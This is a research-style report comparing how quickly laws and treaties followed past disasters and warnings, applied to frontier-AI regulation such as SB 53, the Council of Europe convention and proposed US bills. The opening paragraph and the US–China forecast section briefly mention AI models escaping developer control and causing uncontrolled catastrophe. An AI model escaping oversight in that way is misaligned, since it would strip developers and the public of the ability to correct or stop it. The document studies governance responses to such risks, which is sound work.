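SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, a cyberattack that AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not cover hiring software or deepfakes.

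The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for the largest companies.

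SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework legally binding but lets the developer write most of it. The law sets no maximum level of risk for all developers, and the state does not approve models before release. A vague framework may be easier to comply with than a precise one.

### The Council of Europe convention

The first international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT, and opened it for signature on 5 September. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day.

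The Council of Europe adopted the convention quickly, partly because it had begun studying a possible treaty in 2019. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council. It still lacked them at the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. The same gap between signature and legal force delayed many of the treaties on weapons.

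Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, do not discriminate and do not undermine democratic institutions. The obligations apply fully to public authorities, but each party may choose other measures to address risks from private companies. Activities that protect national security are exempt, and there are no fines. Even once in force, the convention would do little about an accident with a powerful model unless countries also passed their own laws.

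### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has legislated on one AI hazard, the sharing of intimate images without consent, in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Three major proposals on the most advanced models were before Congress in early December 2026, and the publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

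Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

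These proposals go much further than SB 53, but they are far from becoming law. Any bills that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if it became law in December 2026, they would not apply until about June 2028, five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

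### Durations from ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release is a convenient common starting point because it serves as the triggering event for general-purpose AI, though experts had warned of far more extreme risks from AI years earlier. The table leaves out the EU's rules on high-risk uses because the Commission proposed them before ChatGPT existed. The American row is censored at December 2026.

| Rule and date | Main hazards covered | Years from ChatGPT (30 November 2022) |
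|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures take effect, 15 August 2023 | Politically forbidden content, discrimination, misuse of personal data | 0.7 |
| Council of Europe convention adopted, 17 May 2024 | Harm to human rights and democracy | 1.5 |
| Council of Europe convention enters into force | The same | More than 3 at the end of 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply, 2 August 2025 | Undocumented models and copyright; for the most powerful models, large-scale harm | 2.7 |
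| California's SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harm from the most powerful models | 3.1 |
| EU can fine providers of general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | The same as the EU duties | 3.7 |
| US federal statute on the safety of advanced models | None passed | More than 4 |

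## Why some rules came in months and others in decades

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986, governments negotiated two treaties in five months, and the first entered into force a month later. None of the six main cases produced a treaty nearly as fast. Researchers who study AI governance attribute the speed to conditions already in place, including an international agency that could organize the drafting. This explanation fits Chernobyl, but some of the conditions don't fit other cases well. The treaties also demanded little. Governments agreed to report accidents and help each other afterwards, but not to build safer reactors.

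### Five months from Chernobyl to a treaty

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl explosion until workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected the fallout two days later. By then neighbouring countries had lost time they could have used to keep children indoors and cows off contaminated grass. No broadly binding treaty required Moscow to warn them.

On 5 May 1986 the G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, criticized the Soviet silence and called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) also predicts that nuclear power, properly managed, will become more widely used. The Japanese hosts had a secret plan of 1 May, later declassified, both to reaffirm the need for nuclear power and to set up an international system for sharing information about accidents (The Japan Times, 2017).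 A duty to report suited governments that wanted to keep building reactors, because it treated Soviet secrecy as the problem. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, needed to repair his country's reputation, and on 14 May he too proposed an early-warning system.

Both sides already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and publishes safety standards for it. The agency's board decided on 21 May to call a meeting of experts. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed by consensus on two texts, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a convention on emergency help, usually called the Assistance Convention. A special session of the agency's General Conference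 adopted both on 26 September, and they opened for signature that day.

The experts finished in under four weeks because they had earlier texts to work from. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces the groundwork to 1959, when the IAEA first planned how to help a country after a radiation accident. Four Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, and the agency circulated model agreements in 1967. In 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting releases that cross borders. The guidelines were voluntary, but the negotiators could use them as the basis for binding rules. The Geneva Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty also came out of short final negotiations that followed years of preparation.

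The conditions for entry into force were also unusually easy to meet. Each convention needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signing, without later ratification. The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October, so three states must have consented almost at once. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987.

The same agency could be much slower. In 1974, its staff began studying a treaty to protect nuclear material from theft, and the treaty opened for signature in March 1980. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, it then took almost seven years to collect the 21 ratifications it needed. It entered into force on 8 February 1987, 18 days before the Assistance Convention, which governments had started drafting only the previous summer.

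### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission criticized both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which changed its requirements for training and emergency planning. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, the regulator published binding rules requiring emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant.

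The Three Mile Island accident produced no treaty of its own. Other governments asked for information and reviewed their own plants, but none had received dangerous fallout, and American regulators could correct the faults themselves. But the accident did prompt work on the IAEA guidelines that negotiators used in 1986, so whether it counts as a failed warning depends on how long a period one considers. If the Early Notification Convention is partly a response to it, the lag was 7.6 years.

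On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. IAEA members adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that September, about as quickly as they had adopted the Chernobyl conventions, but the plan was not binding. The Peace Palace Library's *30 years after Chernobyl* quotes a passage that asks states to "give due consideration to the possibility of joining" treaties on compensation.

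After Fukushima, attempts to make binding changes to international nuclear safety treaties failed. Russia proposed an amendment to the Early Notification Convention, but it never reached a diplomatic conference. Switzerland proposed one to the main treaty on reactor safety, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* lists stronger peer review, in which countries examine each other's safety reports, among the improvements after the accident. Japan went further, with a new nuclear regulator by September 2012 and new reactor safety rules in July 2013.

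Earlier success may help explain this result. In 1986 the law had an obvious gap, since no general treaty required a country to warn its neighbours. By 2011 governments had filled that gap, and the remaining proposals concerned how they ran their own reactors.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

American regulators responded to the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in five weeks by extending a safeguard that exchanges already used. A *circuit breaker* halts trading when prices fall too far. The existing circuit breakers stopped the whole market, and the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. On 6 May the index fell by at most 9.16%, so trading continued while some individual shares lost almost all their value. The rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published on 10 June applied circuit breakers to individual shares.

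The rules were cautious. According to a legal analysis quoted in *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, they began as a trial lasting until December, covered only some securities, and did not operate in the first 15 or last 25 minutes of the trading day.

The SEC acted before it knew what had caused the crash. Its joint report with the futures regulator appeared on 30 September, and American prosecutors did not charge a London trader with contributing to the crash until 2015. A trading halt limits the damage from a sudden fall whatever the cause, so the SEC did not need to wait for an explanation.

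### The pandemic agreement

SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread from China to other countries in early 2003. In May 2005 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new, binding International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to report outbreaks that might spread abroad. The lag of about two years is a little misleading, because WHO's members had asked for a revision of the existing regulations in 1995.

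Critics said WHO declared an emergency too late in the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, but no new treaty followed. In December 2021, almost two years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, governments agreed to negotiate one. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, 5.3 years after the declaration.

The agreement was still not in force in 2026. Its negotiators had postponed the hardest question, what countries should receive in return for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of any vaccines that companies develop from those samples. Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt an annex on this exchange, which negotiators were due to present in May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it can take effect. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says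 that important guidance on vaccine access and funding is missing or non-binding. The United States has left WHO and did not join the final negotiations.

The older International Health Regulations offered a quicker route. Governments amended them in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. Silence counts as consent under this procedure, so one country's slow parliament does not delay the others. The adjustments that tighten the Montreal Protocol work in a similar way.

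Chatham House blames part of the poor international response on the dispute over the virus's origin. Governments that suspected a laboratory accident and those that favoured natural transmission from animals could not agree on who, if anyone, was at fault. This probably damaged cooperation, but the disagreement over vaccines and samples would have remained even if everyone had agreed on the origin.

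### Exploding steamboats

Steamboat boilers burst on American rivers for decades before Congress passed an effective law. In an early disaster, the *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River in June 1816. Owners competed on speed, and crews could go faster by raising the steam pressure. President Andrew Jackson told Congress in December 1833 that legislation was needed. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, was already using government money to study why boilers exploded, and in 1836 it proposed a detailed law.

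On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati. About 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board were killed or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law ten weeks later, on 7 July, but left out most of the technical detail that the Franklin Institute had recommended. The law required boats to have a certificate of inspection but did not define a safe boiler. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who applied different standards. People who understood boilers often had a financial interest in building them, which disqualified them from being inspectors.

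The explosions continued, and on 30 August 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law. It specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. The *Henry Clay* had burned on the Hudson River a month earlier, killing at least 70 people, but the bill was already before Congress.

Enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand. Congress created a national inspection service with uniform standards in 1871. A weak law had followed the *Moselle* explosion by ten weeks, but a strong one came 36 years after the *Washington* explosion, and a system that could enforce it consistently took almost 55.

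### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of why governments suddenly act on problems they have long ignored. He drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, and described three "streams" that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as needing action, perhaps after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists refine proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organized interests.

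A *policy window* opens when a crisis or a change of government makes it possible to join a recognized problem, a proposed solution and political support. The people who join them, whom Kingdon calls "policy entrepreneurs", often already have a favoured solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough. Few proposals can be worked out from nothing in that time, which helps explain why an existing draft matters so much. But Kingdon was explaining how subjects reach the American government's agenda, and treaties must also be negotiated and ratified, long after public attention has faded.

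Researchers have used this account to ask whether an AI "warning shot", an event that makes a future danger seem real, would lead to an international agreement. They propose five conditions that make one more likely:

- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests are aligned.
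- A workable solution is available.

The second and third conditions concern Kingdon's problem stream, the fourth concerns his politics stream, and the fifth concerns his policy stream. The proposal mainly adds an emphasis on institutions to Kingdon's framework. It is based on four histories: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and pandemics up to COVID-19.

Chatham House lists different conditions: an event people see as a shared crisis, an authority others accept as legitimate, existing channels for turning decisions into action, and aligned incentives. Its cases are the financial crisis of 2007–08, COVID-19, and WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of an international body responsible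 for such attacks.

Chatham House also expects better results when a crisis harms all the major powers equally. Chernobyl does not fit this pattern, because the Soviet Union suffered far more than any other major power and was also to blame.

### Testing the five conditions

The table rates each condition as it stood when the event happened. If the conditions were rated when the rule passed, political alignment would be present almost by definition, since a rule cannot pass without enough support. The ratings are judgements, and someone else might rate several conditions differently. Durations are in years from the event to the step named.

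| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Available solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1, SEC rules published |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within weeks | Yes | 0.5, first convention in force |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty of its own; 1.4, US rules published |
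| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | No new treaty |
| COVID-19 emergency declared, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | 5.3, agreement adopted |
| *Washington* steamboat explosion, 1816 | No | No | No | No | No | 36.2, effective US law passed |
| Ozone hole reported, 1985 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | 2.3, Montreal Protocol signed |
| Gas attack at Ypres, 1915 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 10.2, Geneva Protocol signed |
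| British paper on biological weapons, 1968 | Yes | No event | No event | No | Partly | 3.7, convention opens for signature |
| Berg letter on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | No harm yet | No harm yet | Partly | Partly | 2.5, Cambridge ordinance passed |
| Castle Bravo nuclear test, 1954 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9.6, Partial Test Ban Treaty in force |
| Facebook research leaked, 2021 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | 3.2, Australian age limit passed |
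| ChatGPT released, 2022 | Yes | No harm yet | No harm yet | Partly | Partly | 2.7, EU duties for general-purpose models apply |

Of the possible explanations, whether an institution already existed to deal with the hazard best fits the difference in lags. The three longest lags, for steamboats, gas and nuclear tests, all began when no established body was fully able to deal with the hazard. But having an institution is not enough, since the IAEA already existed at the time of Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and neither accident led directly to a new treaty. The older cases also come from periods with fewer international bodies and regulators, so the age of a case may explain some of the difference.

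Knowing who or what caused a harm makes little difference to how quickly rules follow. Governments knew who had released the gas at Ypres and whose bomb had contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*, yet the treaties on gas weapons and nuclear testing each took about ten years. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and the SEC published rules in response to the flash crash before investigators had explained it. Knowing the cause may matter most when someone must accept blame or pay compensation.

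Cross-border harm separates Chernobyl from Three Mile Island, but it was also present in the much slower cases of gas and nuclear testing. National rules do not require it, as China showed by regulating chatbots eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release with no foreign accident to respond to. However, the conditions were meant only for international agreements, so applying them to the rows that end in a national or EU rule goes beyond their intended use.

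Aligned politics and an available solution look like more convincing explanations, since both of the fastest cases had them. They are also the easiest to find in hindsight, because someone who knows that a treaty succeeded will look for shared interests and probably find some. Governments can also make a solution available by narrowing the problem. Negotiators had no acceptable way to inspect underground nuclear tests, so they agreed on a ban that left those tests out. Biological weapons became easier to ban once governments stopped insisting on inspections.

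The table is weak evidence for any of the conditions, partly because they were drawn from four of the cases in it. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and COVID-19 were therefore bound to fit reasonably well. There are also too many conditions for so few cases, since five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations and four cases can show at most four of them. If one of the four had turned out differently, the list of conditions would have been different too. Chatham House's list also fits Chernobyl fairly well, which shows how easily one case can support more than one explanation.

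Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a crisis that met all five conditions and produced no rules would be less likely to appear in a list of precedents. A better test would have people rate many crises against the conditions without knowing what followed, then compare their ratings with the outcomes. The researchers who proposed the conditions accept that these overlap and offer them as a rough guide rather than a way to predict events. They are reasonable for that purpose, and the advice to prepare institutions and draft texts in advance has better support than the rest.

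### A duty to warn and a limit on the technology

The Early Notification Convention requires a state that has had an accident to report immediately what happened, when and where, and then to supply information that helps others limit the harm. This duty applies only if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and if it has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. In practice, the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether the accident meets these conditions.

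The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, so reporting them is optional. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a collection from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), calls this omission regrettable and explains that the nuclear powers would not accept international regulation of their military activities.

A later incident showed how narrow the duty is. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied being the source and no state reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to threaten health, so there may have been no legal duty to report it.

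The convention has still been widely accepted, with 136 parties according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. According to the IAEA record, Hungary's delegate at the session that adopted it called the measures "merely the first step along the road"; the next steps took much longer.

| Rule in force | What it requires | Years from Chernobyl (26 April 1986) |
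|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, 27 October 1986 | Warn other countries of an accident | 0.5 |
| Assistance Convention, 26 February 1987 | Cooperate on emergency help | 0.8 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 24 October 1996 | Regulate civil nuclear power plants and report to other parties | 10.5 |
| Revised Paris Convention on compensation, 1 January 2022 | Make plant operators liable for more kinds of damage and larger sums | 35.7 |

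The Convention on Nuclear Safety comes closest to limiting the technology, but it sets no detailed technical standards and has no penalties. Parties report on their plants, and other governments review the reports. Norbert Pelzer, a scholar of nuclear law, calls this an "incentive convention" and considers it the only kind that states will accept on nuclear safety. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, sees the same reluctance in the two earlier conventions, whose parties were determined to keep national control of nuclear matters. Neither convention required the Soviet Union to close its other Chernobyl-type reactors, and Moser counted 17 or 18 still running in 1989.

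The six-month lag is therefore a reasonable precedent for a treaty that obliges governments to tell each other about serious AI accidents, but a poor one for a treaty that limits how capable a model may be or how a company may train it, because this would restrict a government's own industry before anything had gone wrong. Even the narrower treaty might take longer than its 1986 counterpart, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA and no agreed international guidelines on reporting accidents that negotiators could quickly turn into law. California and the EU already require developers to report serious incidents to their own regulators, but not to other countries.

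## Average durations in larger samples of treaties and regulations

Famous cases are a biased sample, but some researchers have timed dozens of treaties or regulations. Their averages mostly fall between one and eight years, far shorter than many of the lags in the six cases. However, each average covers only one stage between a warning and a rule.

### From a warning to the first action

The period between the first scientific warning and the start of government drafting is the hardest to measure. The main collection of dates is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a set of fourteen case studies. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. The table shows three of the substances, with years from the first warning in brackets. For CFCs, it uses this report's own dates, because the agency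 puts the American aerosol ban in 1977, a year before the final rules appeared.

| Substance | First warning | First national rule | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British dust regulations, 1931 (33) | British decision to ban all asbestos, 1998 (100) |
| Tributyltin, a ship paint ingredient | 1970 | French ban on small vessels, 1982 (12) | Global convention in force, 2008 (38) |
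| CFCs | 1974 | US aerosol rules, 1978 (4) | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 (15) |

The asbestos warning came from Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. According to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, the warning was easy to ignore because the diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure and factories were gradually becoming less dusty. A company could always say that conditions had improved and its present workers were safe, and nobody could prove otherwise for decades. The 1931 regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

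Tributyltin, used in ship paint, kept barnacles off hulls but also poisoned other sea life. The European Environment Agency counts from the first reports of female sea snails growing male organs. Biologists had not yet traced the deformity to the paint, so a stricter definition of a first warning would give a later starting date. France acted after oysters in Arcachon Bay had repeatedly failed to breed. Governments adopted the global convention in October 2001, and it entered into force seven years later, according to Professional Mariner.

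These durations show how long a delay can last but not how long one usually lasts, because the editors chose hazards that governments had wrongly believed harmless. They also looked for false alarms, where precautions had proved unnecessary, but found none they considered solid enough to include. According to The Nature Institute, the agency's second volume similarly chose cases in which "early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken", though it also examined 88 alleged false alarms. Even if real false alarms are rare, both volumes leave out most hazards that governments dealt with promptly, and including them would lower the average.

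### Negotiating a treaty

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, built a database of 170 agreements to study how governments bargain over treaties. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, measured how long negotiations took for 168 agreements, from the first written proposal to signature. Agreements made since 1945 took 2.9 years on average.

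When an international organization made the first proposal, security negotiations took longer but other negotiations were shorter. Perhaps an organization's technical knowledge helps with subjects like pollution, whereas governments resent its involvement in military matters. The 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents fit the finding for non-security negotiations, since they were about civil safety and grew out of existing IAEA guidelines.

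An end date also seems to shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that, in a random sample of agreements, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. The suggested reason is that a government will hold out longer for good terms if it must live with them indefinitely. But governments may also put end dates on subjects that are easier to agree about, which would produce the same pattern. There are also clear exceptions, such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has no end date but took only ten days of final negotiations. One disadvantage of a temporary treaty is that the parties must bargain again when it runs out.

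Trade negotiations take roughly as long. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* gives an average of 28 months for 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009, from the day governments announced talks to the day they reached a deal. Rose and Moser (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found that talks took longer when more countries took part or when the countries were from different regions, and less time between richer and more open economies.

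All these samples consist of agreements, so their averages leave out talks that failed, such as those on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

### From adoption to entry into force

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 took to enter into force for the European parties that had accepted them. The average was 4.2 years, ranging from 3.0 years for the fastest of the 31 parties to 6.5 for the slowest. Because Korula counted each party separately, a country that joined late raised the average even if the treaty was already in force elsewhere.

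The subject of the treaty made more difference than the type of government. On average, treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years, those on nuclear and security issues 3.9, and those on pollution of rivers and seas 5.2. Korula had expected communist governments to differ from democracies, because they had no real parliaments to persuade, but found no significant difference. The Nordic countries took 3.5 years, compared with 4.3 for the rest of Europe.

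Korula suggests that atmospheric treaties moved quickly because they received more publicity and more attention from campaigners and scientists. Countries where more people worried about climate change did tend to ratify environmental treaties sooner (a correlation of −0.49). Concern about local drinking water was associated with slower ratification. The opinion data covered only 14 countries and the European Community, so a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

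An earlier study by Bertram Spector, which Korula cites, found a longer average of 5.8 years for 33 international environmental agreements over seven decades. Spector also found that ratification tended to take longer for complex agreements, and probably for those that affected business interests, which could organize opposition at home.

Both samples included only treaties that had entered into force. Korula therefore left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982 but which entered into force only in 1994, two years after the study appeared.

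Such an omission can change the average considerably, as the weapons treaties covered earlier show. Four of them signed since 1960 are in force: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. These took an average of 6.0 years from signature to entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been waiting for more than 30 years. Including it raises the average to at least 10.8 years, and the average will keep rising until the treaty enters into force or governments abandon it.

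### American workplace standards

National regulators don't need other countries' consent, but they can still be slow. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for most American workplaces, issued 58 significant standards from 1981 to 2010. These took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit that Moran (2012), a GAO director, presented to a Senate committee in *Workplace Safety and Health*. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

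The 93-month average runs from when OSHA first told the public it was working on a standard to when it published the final rule. It leaves out any earlier years in which scientists warned of the danger and the agency did nothing. On average, OSHA took 54 months to do the research and analysis needed for a proposed rule, and another 39 months to get from the proposal to the final rule.

| Decade of final rule | Standards | Average months from first notice | Average months from proposed rule |
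|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |

Officials and outside experts blamed much of the delay on procedures that Congress, presidents and the courts had added, mostly since 1980. OSHA has to show that each affected industry can comply, which means visiting many workplaces. When the law requires OSHA to consult small businesses, the consultation takes about eight months. Courts also demand stronger evidence from OSHA than from many other agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new limit on benzene because the agency had not first shown that exposure under the existing limit posed a significant risk.

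Changing priorities also caused delays. In the 1990s OSHA concentrated on a rule about repetitive strain and other ergonomic injuries, and several other standards had to wait. Congress repealed the ergonomics rule in 2001, a few months after OSHA issued it.

OSHA has a faster procedure for when workers face a "grave danger". It can issue an emergency standard, but it must replace that standard with a permanent one within six months. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) notes that OSHA had not used this power since 1983 because the evidence was so hard to assemble. OSHA used it again in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the Supreme Court blocked one of the resulting rules, which required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested.

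GAO's average also leaves out standards that were unfinished in 2012. By then OSHA had been working on silica dust since 1997, on beryllium since 2000 and on walking surfaces since 2003. It issued all three standards in 2016 and early 2017, after roughly 19, 17 and 13 years. Adding them to the original 58 would raise the average only slightly, from 93 months to about 98, but other standards were also unfinished, and projects that OSHA abandons never enter the average.

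### The EU's legislative procedure

EU laws usually take much less time once the European Commission has proposed them. Under the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP), Parliament and the Council adopt a law at first reading if they settle their differences early; otherwise it goes to a second. In the 2019–2024 term, laws adopted at first reading took an average of 17 months and those adopted at second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). The Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% of files finished at first reading and 14% at second, so the overall average was about 20 months.

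The EU figure excludes the Commission's preparatory work, so it is best compared with the 39 months OSHA needed after proposing a rule. The EU took about half as long. The AI Act took much longer than the average EU law, with 37 months between the proposal and the Council's final approval, even though it passed at first reading.

The EU figures also show how an average rises as slow cases finish. Six months before the end of the term, the averages were 15 months for first readings and 37 for second readings, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024). Both had risen by two months by the end of the term. The laws that took longest were still under negotiation at the earlier count, so it excluded them.

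### A forecast for an American–Chinese agreement

In 2023 an AI governance researcher used averages of this kind to forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to the training runs that produce the most advanced AI models. The agreement would aim to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI that people could not control. The researcher started with five reference classes and gave each a weight.

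| Reference class | What the clock measures | Mean, in years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% |
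| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% |

Multiplying each mean by its weight and adding the results gives the starting estimate:

(0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2) = 4.5 years

The safeguards agreements have a large effect on this result. In these agreements, countries without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Without these agreements, the average is 3.3 years, because the other four classes contribute 2.66 years on 80% of the weight (2.66 ÷ 0.8).

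There is a good argument for excluding safeguards agreements, because their durations are measured to entry into force and so include a legal step that the other four classes leave out. But these agreements deal with inspection, and limits on AI training would need intrusive verification. Excluding them may make the average more consistent but less relevant to AI.

The five classes are also not fully independent. The fourth and fifth both come from Simonelli's data and together carry half the weight, and every agreement in the fifth is also in the fourth.

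The forecaster then adjusted the estimate to 4 years, with a 90% interval of 2 to 8 years, mainly on the grounds that governments afraid of a catastrophe would bargain faster than usual. The forecaster recognized that they might instead go slowly while they learned which precautions worked. The adjustment is a personal judgement, but both 3.3 and 4.5 years lie well inside the interval, which limits how much it matters.

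The 4 years run from the moment when leaders and the public in both countries become so alarmed about AI that drastic measures are politically possible. The forecaster expected formal talks to begin within months of that moment, which is a more doubtful assumption. Talks did begin within months of the Chernobyl accident, but the nuclear powers took 4.7 years to open talks on a test ban after the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, and negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began 19 months after scientists reported the ozone hole.

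The forecast also applies only if the talks are serious enough to succeed eventually. The forecaster put the chance of such talks at about 40%, even if the alarm came and campaigners pushed hard for an agreement. This estimate multiplies a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to propose by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. The forecaster looked for data on how often governments conclude the agreements they propose, but found none.

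### Why the averages cannot be added up

The sum of Simonelli's 2.9 years of negotiation and Korula's 4.2 years of ratification, about seven years, is not a reliable estimate of how long a treaty takes, because the two figures come from different samples. Simonelli's agreements cover many subjects, while Korula's are all environmental and have European parties. If both figures came from the same treaties, their sum would be the average total, just as OSHA's averages of 54 and 39 months add up to 93.

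Each average also includes only the cases that completed the stage it measures. A treaty that governments sign quickly but never bring into force, like the Washington treaty of 1922 on poison gas, lowers the average negotiation time but does not affect the average ratification time. Adding the two averages underestimates the total time because it ignores the chance that a signed treaty will stall.

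Ranges are even harder to combine, because the slowest negotiation and the slowest ratification may belong to different treaties. A longer negotiation, for example, may settle objections that would otherwise delay ratification. Adding the longest times together can therefore give a total longer than any treaty took.

The sum should not include the figures for OSHA and the EU, because a government can write its own law while it negotiates a treaty. The asbestos and tributyltin figures also overlap with the others. Tributyltin's 38 years already include the negotiation of the global convention and the seven years before it entered into force.

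### What the faster treaties leave out

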